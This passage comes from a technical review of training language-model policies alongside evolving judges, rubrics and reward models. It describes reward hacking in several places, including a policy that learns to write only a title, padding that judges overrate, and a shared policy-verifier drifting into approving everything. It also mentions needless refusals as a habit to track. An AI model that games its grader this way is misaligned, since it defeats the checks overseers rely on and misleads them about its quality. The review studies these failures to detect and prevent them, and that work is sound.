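The benefit also depended on the starting model. Replacing fixed rubrics with alternating updates raised OLMo-3-7B only from 63.9% to 64.0%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 42.2% to 43.8%, but it reached 46.9% with a frozen rubric writer already trained in the Qwen run, rather than one that adapted to Llama's own answers.

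### Rewriting the grading prompt during training

A judge can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) keeps the judge frozen and has a second frozen model rewrite the judge's prompt. In this method, Meta Policy Optimization, the second model reads the current rubric and a sample of recent answers with their scores. It looks for exploits and mistakes, drafts a revision for each sampled answer and merges the drafts into one rubric.

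They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write essays, with 40 revisions, one every ten batches. GPT-4o compared the finished policies. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Grading prompt | Elo with a 32-billion-parameter grader | Elo with a 72-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 794 | 889 |
| Initial prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt refined automatically beforehand, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
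| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

The lead over the best fixed prompt corresponds to a win rate of 62% with the smaller grader and 68% with the larger. With the expert's prompt and the larger grader, the policy learned to write only a title, which often earned 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, but they used the same random seed. Policies trained with revised prompts also wrote only a title at times, but later revisions fixed the problem. In a separate comparison, revised prompts beat a fixed prompt that researchers had improved by hand over more than 60 training runs.

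Results on other tasks were less consistent. Accuracy at predicting people's ethical verdicts was 68.6% with revision and 63.8% with the initial prompt. On mathematics, accuracy was 50.4% with revision, 48.8% with the initial prompt and 49.3% with the automatically refined fixed prompt. For summaries, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the refined fixed prompt, although the revised prompts gave summaries closer to human references. GPT-4o had helped refine the fixed prompt, so it may have favoured its own criteria.

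Revising the judge's prompt changes what a score means. The same essays got lower marks under later prompts because the criteria were more demanding. Later prompts also had more points available in total, and Kim and colleagues trained on raw points. Doubling every score difference has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL penalty, so the policy may have become freer to move away from the reference model as the point total rose.

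#### Testing a revision before using it

Li, Chen and colleagues add a test before each change to the scoring system. Every five steps, a designer model examines recent answers and proposes several new versions, which can alter the criteria, the way the grader scores them or the formula that combines them. The method runs the old and new versions on the same answers and adopts a new one only if it corrects the old version's fault without disturbing good scores elsewhere.

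The policy had 4 billion parameters, and three other models graded its final answers.

| What changes during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Policy only, with fixed rubrics for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Policy only, with the final scoring system from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Policy and criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Policy and whole system, with no option to keep the old version | 56.8 | 63.9 |
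| Policy and whole system, with that option | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On roleplay, training with fixed rubrics made the policy slightly worse, and two earlier methods that adapt only the criteria did no better, scoring 59.6 and 58.6. Using the final system from the start also failed. A system suited to the faults of late answers may be poorly suited to early ones, which would explain why the order of revisions mattered. On writing, all the trained policies scored within a point of each other.

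The tests keep a bad revision from taking effect merely because it is new. But models also diagnose the faults and set the standard for a good score, so the tests can't catch a mistake that the designer and grader share.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a large model to look for exploits and propose penalties while training continues, and a smaller model to apply the penalties to every answer. Policy training therefore doesn't have to wait for the slow search.

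### How long each turn should last

None of these studies compared alternating with simultaneous updates. The two-answer model favours updating the judge first, but the closest evidence from language models is EvoLM's test of turn length, in which the writer and policy change almost together at $K = 2$.

| Steps per turn ($K$) | Policy turns in 500 policy steps | Policy's average | Rubrics' accuracy on a fixed benchmark |
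|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 67.9% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 50 | 68.5% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 25 | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Very short turns lowered the score by 1.4 points but did not cause a collapse. About half of that drop came from the same coding test that produced much of EvoLM's lead over the frozen writer. The best turn length may be near 50, but the results are consistent with any length from 10 to 100.

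When turns are too short, neither model learns much before the other one changes. Delays in the training system make this worse, as they did in the two-answer model. EvoLM generates answers up to four steps ahead of the update that uses them, so with two-step turns, some answers may have been generated before the latest switch.

Turns that are too long give the policy more time to exploit one version of the rubric. At $K = 50$, the policy writes 25,600 answers before the rubric writer changes, and at $K = 100$, 51,200. The longest turns gave the most accurate rubrics on the fixed benchmark but not the best policy. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute the weaker policy to rubrics that had fallen behind its current answers.

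A turn length measured in steps does not transfer well between systems. Meta Policy Optimization revises its essay rubric after only 640 answers, and the effect of a step also depends on the learning rate and KL penalty. Setting each model's turn length by what that model is still gaining is safer. The policy's turn should end when many more groups of answers tie, or at the first sign of overoptimisation. The writer's turn should end when its rubrics stop improving on held-out pairs of current answers, preferably pairs with outside labels.

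The interval between rubric revisions can also grow as the run proceeds. Kim and colleagues found that most useful changes to the essay rubric came in the first five to ten revisions. In a 400-batch run, revising every ten batches for the first 100 and every 50 after that would take 16 revisions, compared with 40 if the interval stayed at ten. Because a new exploit can still appear late, a fall in quality on an outside evaluation should trigger an extra revision.

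## Training without outside labels or with one model in both roles

EvoLM trains its rubric writer on labels produced within the training loop, and it uses one set of weights both to answer questions and to write the rubrics. Developers can choose either feature without the other, since two separate models can train on labels they make themselves, and one model can fill both roles using labels from people or programs.

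Self-made labels can confirm a mistake that the policy and judge share, as in the self-confirming case of the two-answer model. When the policy and judge share weights, the policy's score can rise because the judge has become more lenient, even if the answers stay the same.

### Self-rewarding language models

The best-known early method used one model in both roles and no outside labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. After three rounds it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, and it had also become a better judge.

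*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, they also need a strong base model or earlier training on examples of judging. That paper reran Meta-Rewarding, a successor method in which the model also judges its own verdicts, starting with judging examples written by GPT-4o. Over three iterations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 37.5%. Iterative DPO with a separate frozen reward model did better, raising the same starting model to 47.2%.

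A simple version of self-reward shows what the method can do without outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines an answer's reward as the log-probability that the current model gives it. Each round then fits the new policy so that

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')} = \ln\pi_t(y) - \ln\pi_t(y').$$

If the fit is exact, each round squares the odds of one answer against another. An answer that starts at 60% against a single alternative reaches 69%, 84% and then 96%. This helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right and the model only needs to give it more consistently. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model nearly certain to give it.

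### When the newer answer always wins

Mutual-Taught uses a separate policy and reward model, which together produce all the labels. In each iteration, the policy writes five answers per prompt, the current reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best and worst. Then the old and new policies both answer another set of prompts. The method always labels the new policy's answer as better, and the reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with pairs that the original reward model ranked.

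EvoLM's labels, which are based on the order in which answers were written, also rest on the assumption that the policy has improved. Mutual-Taught adds two safeguards in case it has not. The first compares saved versions of the new policy with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, keeps the best version, and ends training if that version wins less than 60% of the time. The second discards a pair if the new answer scores more than one standard deviation below the old one. Both safeguards use the old reward model's scores, so they can detect a decline only if it shows up in those scores.

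| What the policy update did to the answer | Old reward model's view of the new answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Improved it | Better | Kept, with a correct label |
| Improved it | Slightly worse | Kept, and corrects the reward model |
| Improved it | Much worse | Discarded, so the correction is lost |
| Made it worse | Better | Kept, and reinforces the reward model's error |
| Made it worse | Slightly worse | Kept, and teaches a new error |
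| Made it worse | Much worse | Discarded |

The fourth row is the most dangerous because training pushes the policy towards answers that the old reward model overrates. For example, if that model scores padded answers slightly too high, the policy learns to pad, the padded answers pass the filter, and the updated reward model overrates padding even more.

In a longer run that tests how reliable the safeguards are, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* divided the policy's training prompts into four parts and ran four iterations.

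| Iteration | Win rate over the previous policy, by the loop's own reward model | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth iteration, the reward model still rated the new policy higher, although the policy's benchmark score had fallen by 4.6 points. Another reward-model update would have labelled the worse policy's answers as better. The 60% threshold stopped the run in time, but a 55% threshold would not have. One run can't show that 60% is right elsewhere, so the safest check for such a loop is an outside measure of whether the latest update helped.

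The method worked well within its limits. In the main experiment, which used two policy updates with one reward-model update between them, the win rate judged by GPT-4 reached 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for three iterations against the frozen reward model. The updated reward model also improved a different policy, a Mistral model, which scored 45.5% when trained against it and 42.0% when trained against the original. Errors had little time to build up, and every reward-model update started from the original weights. Those weights already contained what the reward model had learned from earlier preference data, so outside labels still influenced training even though no new ones were added.

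The paper also offers a proof that the loop improves at every step, but the proof assumes that the self-made labels are unbiased, which is in doubt. It also measures improvement by the average score under the loop's own reward model, which it shows never falls. That average would rise if the reward model added ten points to every answer, even if the answers were no better.

### Why more problems can make label-free training fail

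Majority-vote training, as in TTRL, needs no trained judge. If each problem is considered separately, this training can only make the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. That explains why wrong majorities persist, but not why a model eventually gives the same answer to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed an explanation based on the fact that every problem trains the same network. Some changes to the weights move all the answers in the same direction, for example towards short answers or a particular number. The two-answer model leaves out this connection between prompts.

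Take $N$ problems that each have two possible answers, A and B. Problem $i$ gives A with log-odds $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The part $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the common part affects each answer. With three samples per problem, the average push from majority voting is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of A. The push favours A if $p$ is above one half and B if it is below. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all the problems, then

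$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle .$$

The first term makes the most likely answer to a problem even more likely. This term shrinks as problems are added, because each one comes up less often, but the second term does not, because every problem contributes to the part they have in common.

If half the problems favour A and half favour B, the pushes cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero, but random sampling soon upsets the balance slightly. While most problems are undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%, a small common shift towards A creates a further push towards A. Outside that range, the problems resist the shift. The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the common shift carries them all to one side. Adding problems slows the settling and gives the shift more time to grow.

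Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the common shift wins:

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a favourite answer that began at 62%, the critical number of problems was about 536. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces the critical number by a factor of four to five. Well above the critical number, the self-assigned reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. Below it, accuracy stayed near 80%. Staying below the critical number therefore avoids collapse in this model but does not correct the answers that were wrong at the start.

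The theory fits a pattern in language models. Ding cites a study by He and colleagues in which label-free training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Models whose initial answers were less certain also did worse.

The most direct test of the mechanism used a small Transformer that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. Swapping the groups always reverses the correct answer, so Ding built a version of the network whose output had to reverse too. That removed the common direction, and the network never collapsed. Adding the direction back caused collapses again, and nearly every run failed when the added direction was strong.

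Predicting which networks would fail was much harder. A simulation based on measurements of each network before training put the probability of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases. Always predicting collapse would have been correct at least as often. One network that appeared safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Some of the errors occurred because the influence of one problem on another changed as the network trained.

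Ding also tried rewarding the network for giving A and B equally often overall, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network stopped giving one answer to everything and instead learned another rule unrelated to the task, a failure that a developer who checks only for identical answers would miss. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so developers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are safe. It does give them a reason to distrust a successful pilot on a hundred problems before a label-free run on ten thousand.

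### How leniency raises a shared model's reward

When one model both answers and judges, it has another way to raise its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies this on prompts with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier answers them, and the policy's reward depends on the number of yes answers. Progress is easy to measure on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, because a program can check the requirements exactly.

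The method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 73.9% to 84.2% with a separate frozen verifier of 20 billion parameters, and to 85.0% with one of 120 billion. When the policy served as its own verifier without further precautions, its score fell to 55.1% by step 400.

Dash and colleagues call the failure *always-yes collapse*. The verifier approves nearly every item. Poor answers then get the same reward as good ones, so the policy has nothing left to learn from.

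The first cause is that the policy and verifier begin as the same model, so they share its errors. If the model miscounts a nine-line poem as having ten lines, it may write one when asked for ten lines and then mark it correct. The verifier is therefore least reliable on the mistakes the policy is most likely to make. Taking several votes from the same verifier reduces random error but doesn't remove this shared bias.

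The second cause appears in the gradient. Let $v_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the model gives its own answer, where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[v_\theta(x,y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[v_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{write answers that score higher}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{score the same answers higher}} .$$

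The second term is zero when the judge is a separate model, because the policy's weights don't affect the scoring. If the policy and judge share weights, both terms raise the reward.

Suppose the policy meets 60% of the requirements, and the verifier approves 90% of the met requirements and 30% of the unmet ones. The average score is 0.66. If the policy improves until it meets 70% of the requirements, the score rises to 0.72. The score also rises to 0.72 if the answers stay the same but the verifier begins to approve 45% of the unmet requirements. Both changes raise the reward by the same amount, and the second may be much easier to learn.

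Whether an optimiser follows the second term depends on how developers write the update. If the program treats scores as fixed numbers and trains only on the answers, it leaves the term out, although this training can still change the verifier indirectly. If the program also rewards the text in which the model reaches its verdicts, the update optimises directly for leniency. In the run that collapsed, Dash and colleagues optimised both roles jointly using the verifier's own reward.

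Another of their experiments helps to separate the two causes. They used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the verifier, so it had the same initial biases but couldn't become more lenient. After 200 steps, the policy scored 73.83%, almost exactly its starting score. The model's own judgement was too weak to improve the policy on this task, but it did no harm while the verifier stayed fixed. The score fell sharply only when the verifier changed along with the policy.

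### Labelled examples, replay and a penalty for approval

Dash and colleagues stabilise the shared model by training it as a verifier at the same time. Some training examples come from a fixed set with known labels, which show the model what meeting a requirement means. Others are *replayed* examples, taken from the policy's recent answers and labelled by the verifier's own votes. With eight votes on an item, six or more yes votes make it a positive example, three or fewer make it a negative one, and the method leaves out items with four or five.

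During training, a penalty also makes the verifier less likely to vote yes where approval is most suspect, on individual items in an answer that failed its checklist overall. Answers that pass every item are exempt, so that the verifier can still approve good work.

| Training of the shared model | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
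| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The full method gained 3.1 points. Neighbouring variants' scores differ by only about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts, so the contribution of any one component is uncertain. A more serious limitation is that the runs ended at step 100, while the 55.1% for unprotected training comes from step 400. The remedies may have prevented the collapse or only delayed it.

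The design suggests that the labelled examples matter most in a long training run. If the verifier ever approved everything, every answer would pass its whole checklist and the penalty would apply to none. The replayed examples would all be positive, so training on them would reinforce the approval. Only the fixed labelled set would still train the model to reject some answers.

Sharing weights also lowered performance. The same policy had already reached 82.4% by step 200 when trained with the frozen 20-billion-parameter verifier. A developer who can run a stronger separate judge therefore has little reason to use the policy as its own judge, unless memory or computing time rules out a second model.

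### Shared models that keep their outside labels

Several papers report that one model can learn to be both policy and judge without collapsing. Their methods differ in how much of the reward the model controls, which depends on what rewards the policy and what trains the judge.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge answers. The problems have known answers, so a rule marks each attempt right or wrong, and these marks provide the policy's reward. The method then reuses the marked attempts to train the model to decide whether an answer is right, pick the better of two, or correct a wrong one. The model's judgments never set its own reward during training. It uses them only afterwards, to check its own answers and revise those it rejects.

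The paper attributes part of the benefit to a loop in which better judging improves the policy's reward. But the reward always comes from the rule, so better judging can help the policy only through the shared weights. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads images averaged 58.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.2% when trained only to answer. The 58.8% appears to include self-revision, which raised the answer-only model to 56.6%. If so, the extra training added about 2.2 points.

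For a text-only model of the same size, the lead over answer-only training was 4.8 points on six benchmarks. About two thirds of that lead came from two small contests, where the model solved seven more problems out of 70. The clearest benefit was in judging. Before training, self-revision lowered the image model's average from 49.1% to 39.9% because the model often rejected correct answers.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes three kinds of data in one training run and lets the model reward itself on one of them. A rule marks mathematics and coding answers. For preference data, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$ between its ranking and one made by people or other models. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly, so a model that ranks four answers and gets five of the six pairs right earns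 0.67. On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, scores them all together, and trains on those scores. Training uses only the first two kinds of data for 100 steps, then adds the open-ended prompts.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with training against a separate frozen judge that writes its scores the same way. URPO scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval in all four settings they tried. In mathematics, the difference ranged from 3.0 points in URPO's favor to 0.2 points against it.

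Another comparison shows that the self-assigned rewards contributed. The AlpacaEval score was 44.8 with the open-ended prompts and 31.4 without them, compared with 41.6 for the starting model. The paper's best-known result about judging comes from a different model, which had trained on preferences and checked problems but had never rewarded itself. That model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 83.55 for the separate judge.

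The preference labels were essential to training the judge. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the RewardBench score was 62.4, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. The run still included mathematics problems with checked answers, but the model had no labelled examples of judging to learn from.

Moonshot AI used a related method to train its open-weight model, Kimi K2, on open-ended tasks. According to the model's 2025 technical report, K2 acts as a critic and compares its own answers using written criteria, and these comparisons determine the policy's reward. The critic keeps training on the policy's current answers to tasks whose results a program can verify. The developers expect this training to improve the critic's judgement on open-ended tasks too. The report describes one production system and does not isolate the effect of updating the critic.

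*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) introduces Self-Guide, a method that has an agent write itself a short piece of guidance at each step and also turns that guidance into a reward. A schedule brings in this internal reward once the guidance has had time to improve, then gradually withdraws it. Another reward must therefore guide the policy at the beginning and end. This is almost certainly the environment's own measure of success, since the tasks are household games, science experiments and online shopping. Self-Guide beat training without self-guidance on all three. Training a guidance model beforehand and using its guidance as a reward produced gains that were unstable or did not last.

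### Whether shared weights require outside labels

These results suggest that one model can serve as both policy and judge as long as it keeps receiving outside labels. The table lists the evidence, with the methods that rely least on outside labels at the bottom.

| Method | What rewards the policy | Outside labels during training |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK | A rule | Known answers |
| URPO | A rule, or the model's own scores on open-ended prompts | Known answers and preference rankings |
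| Kimi K2 | Verified results, or the model's own comparisons | Verified results |
| Self-Guide | Probably task success, plus the model's own guidance | Probably task success |
| Soft-SVeRL | The model's own checklist verdicts | A fixed set of labelled verdicts |
| EvoLM | A frozen grader that applies the model's own rubrics | None |
| Self-rewarding | The model's own scores | None |
| SERL | The model's own comparisons | None |

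Training can fail even with outside labels. Lu and colleagues first tried to train the original Llama 3.1 8B model on data that included known answers and preference rankings, and its performance collapsed. Training worked after they switched to a version with extra training on reasoning. They blame the original model's weakness, which would probably have caused trouble with a separate judge too.

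Training can also work without outside labels, at least for a while. Self-rewarding training improved Llama 2 70B for three rounds. EvoLM is stronger evidence because it trained for hundreds of steps with shared weights and self-made labels, and still finished slightly ahead of a version with a frozen rubric writer. But a separate, frozen model applied its rubrics, so although the policy could influence the criteria, it couldn't make the grader approve everything.

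*SERL* (2025) trains one model as both policy and judge, without outside labels or rewards. The model writes several answers and compares them in pairs. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and each verdict's reward is its agreement with the overall ranking that the verdicts produce.

This design blocks always-yes collapse. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is always 50% and a more lenient judge can't raise it. URPO is similarly protected on open-ended prompts because its optimiser subtracts the average score of each group of answers.

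Comparisons do not protect SERL from a shared error, though. Suppose the model always prefers the longer answer. Its verdicts then agree perfectly with the ranking they produce, so the judge earns the highest possible reward while the policy learns to write longer answers. Neither reward would distinguish this bias from accurate judging. Higher scores from another language model would be only weak evidence against the bias, since that model might also prefer long answers.

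The evidence therefore better fits a slightly different rule, that a shared model needs some part of its reward that its own updates can't change. Known answers, human preferences and a frozen grader all meet this requirement, although a policy can still learn to exploit a frozen grader's mistakes. Comparing answers with each other removes the benefit of lenient grading but adds no information about which answer is right.

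None of these studies tests the rule directly. URPO's separate judge was frozen, so the comparison changed both whether the judge was updated and whether it shared the policy's weights. A fairer test would give a separate judge the same labels and update it just as often. Another experiment would take a successful shared model, stop providing outside labels halfway through training, and continue for several hundred steps. If performance held, the labels would have been needed only for the judge's initial training.

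## Recognising instability in a run and correcting it

In the four-iteration run of Mutual-Taught, the loop's own reward model still preferred the newest policy after that policy's benchmark score had fallen. Developers watching only the reward curve would have thought it was another good round. To notice such a failure, they need measurements from outside the loop, taken from the first round onward to give a baseline for later values.

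### What to record each round

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Average on current samples, from both the old and the new judge at each update | Drops at every update and climbs back to the same level |
| Judge's accuracy on current samples | New outside labels, before the judge trains on them | Falls from round to round |
| Judge's accuracy on older samples | A labelled test set kept from each earlier round | Falls after an update, so the judge is forgetting |
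| Outside quality | The same prompts every round, graded by a measure that neither model trains on | Stalls or falls while the judge's score rises |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Drops sharply or keeps rising |
| KL divergence | From the starting policy and from the previous round's policy | Jumps within a round |
| Answer length | Median, and the share of answers that reach the length limit | Grows without a gain in outside quality |
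| Approval rate | Share of answers the judge approves, beside the share that outside labels confirm | The gap widens, or approval nears 0% or 100% |

The entropy of one token choice is $-\sum p\ln p$, summed over the possible tokens. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95%.

The judge's accuracy should be measured among answers to the same prompt, because policy training compares only those. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a mathematics solution would turn out right, then froze it and used it as a judge. From the first 256 tokens of each solution, it ranked right solutions above wrong ones 96% of the time across all problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it did so only 53% of the time, because it had mostly learned to recognise hard problems.

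External evaluations should record the result for each prompt as well as the average. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model started failing questions it used to get right, but its average accuracy didn't reveal this. An oscillating policy could similarly regain old answers while losing newer ones.

The survey also warns that similar changes in reward or entropy can have different causes, so each measurement should be recorded with the versions of both models and any change of settings. In one case it describes, the reward of MiniMax's M1 model would not grow because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them computed different token probabilities, which retraining a judge would not have fixed. The reward grew again after the model's output layer was computed with higher precision.

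### Scoring every saved policy with every saved judge

If developers save the policy and the judge after each round, they can score every policy's answers with every judge. With 200 prompts and four rounds, this takes 800 answers and 3,200 scores.

The numbers in the tables below are invented. Each cell gives the share of a policy's answers that a judge approves. In each round, developers refit the judge on the previous policy's answers and then train the policy against it. For example, policy 2 trains against judge 2, which was refitted on policy 1's answers. Every judge approves all good answers, plus any bad answers that use a trick it does not detect.

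In the tracking run, the share of good answers rises from 50% to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Another 10% of each policy's answers use a new trick, which the next judge learns to reject and later judges still reject.

| Tracking | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Policy 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
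| Policy 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the oscillating run, half of each policy's answers are good. Policies 1 and 3 pad another 40% of theirs, and policies 2 and 4 make another 40% too short. Developers refit each judge on the latest batch alone, so it learns to reject the fault in that batch and stops rejecting the other.

| Oscillation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
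| Policy 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Policy 3 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Policy 4 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

In the chasing run, half the answers are again good, but each policy uses a new trick in 40% of its answers, and the judges retain all they learned from earlier tricks.

| Chasing | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
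| Policy 2 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Policy 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The diagonal cells, which are the scores a training log would contain at the end of each round, are all 90% for both oscillation and chasing. In both runs, each new judge approves only 50% of the previous policy's answers, and training then brings the score back to 90%, so the two reward curves could look identical.

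The cells to the right of the diagonal, where later judges score earlier policies, distinguish the runs. In the tracking run, the next judge approves 50%, 60% and 70% of the first three policies' answers, so the policy is improving even by the stricter standard. In the other two runs, the next judge always approves 50%. A judge from two rounds later approves 90% in the oscillating run, because the judge's old weakness has returned, but still only 50% in the chasing run.

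No later judge exists yet to score the newest policy, and the current judge can overrate it. In the chasing run, judge 4 approves 90% of policy 4's answers and only 50% of each earlier policy's, although policy 4 is no better than they are. Developers should wait for the next judge or for outside labels before treating the latest policy as the best.

Real judges also score on a shifting scale, which can distort such a table. Li and colleagues used nine saved critics to score 16,384 answers from each of ten saved policies. Between the critics saved after 200 and 300 steps, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 92.3% to 93.0%. But among answers that scored above a fixed cut-off, the share that were right fell from 80% to 54%, because many scores had shifted upwards. A safer entry for each cell is how often that judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed reference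 answer to the same prompt.

### Ancestral opponents in coevolution research

Coevolution researchers look for cycling by plotting how well each generation performs against earlier opponents, and the table adapts those plots. Cartlidge and Bullock recount that Cliff and Miller introduced them in 1995 to study simulated pursuit and evasion. Nolfi and Floreano's *master tournament* added opponents from later generations.

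*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) explains why later opponents matter by distinguishing *local* progress, against current opponents, from *historical* progress, against earlier ones, and *global* progress, which also holds against new ones. In the chasing table, every policy scores 90% with all the earlier judges, so a plot limited to those judges would not reveal the problem.

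Saving old opponents does not guarantee global progress either. Simione and Nolfi cite an experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against an archive of past opponents. These robots got better against the archived opponents but were less effective than robots evolved without an archive. Policies could similarly learn to satisfy saved judges without writing better answers.

The predator-prey analogy is limited because a predator gains when its prey does badly, whereas a judge is supposed to give a good policy high marks. A policy's rising score should therefore be checked against something that neither model can change. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) uses a fixed reference set when it evolves prompts, since scores against current rivals cannot establish progress by themselves.

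Developers can supplement the table by marking when particular behaviours become common. Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which the best player in one population chose paper, or the best player in the other chose rock, more than about two thirds of the time, which made the cycle easy to see. For a language model, developers could mark the rounds in which padding, flattery or needless refusals appear in more than a tenth of the answers. Repeated returns of the same habit suggest oscillation, while a succession of new habits suggests chasing.

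### Why shared error can look like tracking

Suppose that in another run half of every policy's answers are good, while the share containing a popular falsehood grows from 10% for policy 1 to 20%, 30% and 40% for the next three. All four judges accept the falsehood as true, so each approves 60% of policy 1's answers, 70% of policy 2's, 80% of policy 3's and 90% of policy 4's.

The diagonal and everything below it match the tracking table. The tables differ only to the right of the diagonal, where later judges in the tracking run lower the marks of earlier policies. The lack of such corrections does not prove a shared error, because there might have been nothing to correct.

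Outside labels on current answers show the difference. Here, accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match those labels.

| Policy | Approval rate, both runs | Good answers, tracking | Judge's accuracy, tracking | Good answers, shared error | Judge's accuracy, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
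| 4 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Old test sets may not reveal the problem because they contain few examples of the falsehood. The people or program supplying the new labels must also be free of the error.

### How many answers to check

To catch this error by the second policy, developers have to distinguish an accuracy of 80% from one of 90%. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. The normal approximation gives the number of answers to check:

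$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+1.282\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 101.$$

A simple version of this test is to check 100 of the judge's answers and raise an alarm if 15 or more are wrong. If the judge is still 90% accurate, the test raises a false alarm 7% of the time. If the judge's accuracy has fallen to 80%, the test misses the fall 8% of the time. Over ten rounds at 90% accuracy, the chance of at least one false alarm is about even, so developers should check a second sample before they change anything.

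The calculation treats 90% as a known baseline. If the earlier accuracy also comes from a sample, developers need about 220 answers from each round. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 360 answers against a known baseline or 750 from each of two rounds. Each answer should come from a different prompt, because answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes.

If shared error is the main concern, checking only the answers that the judge approves takes less work. Among policy 2's approved answers, 86% are good in the tracking run and 71% in the shared-error run. Checking about 66 approved answers is enough to distinguish these figures with the same error rates as before. This method misses good answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

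### What automatic alarms catch and miss

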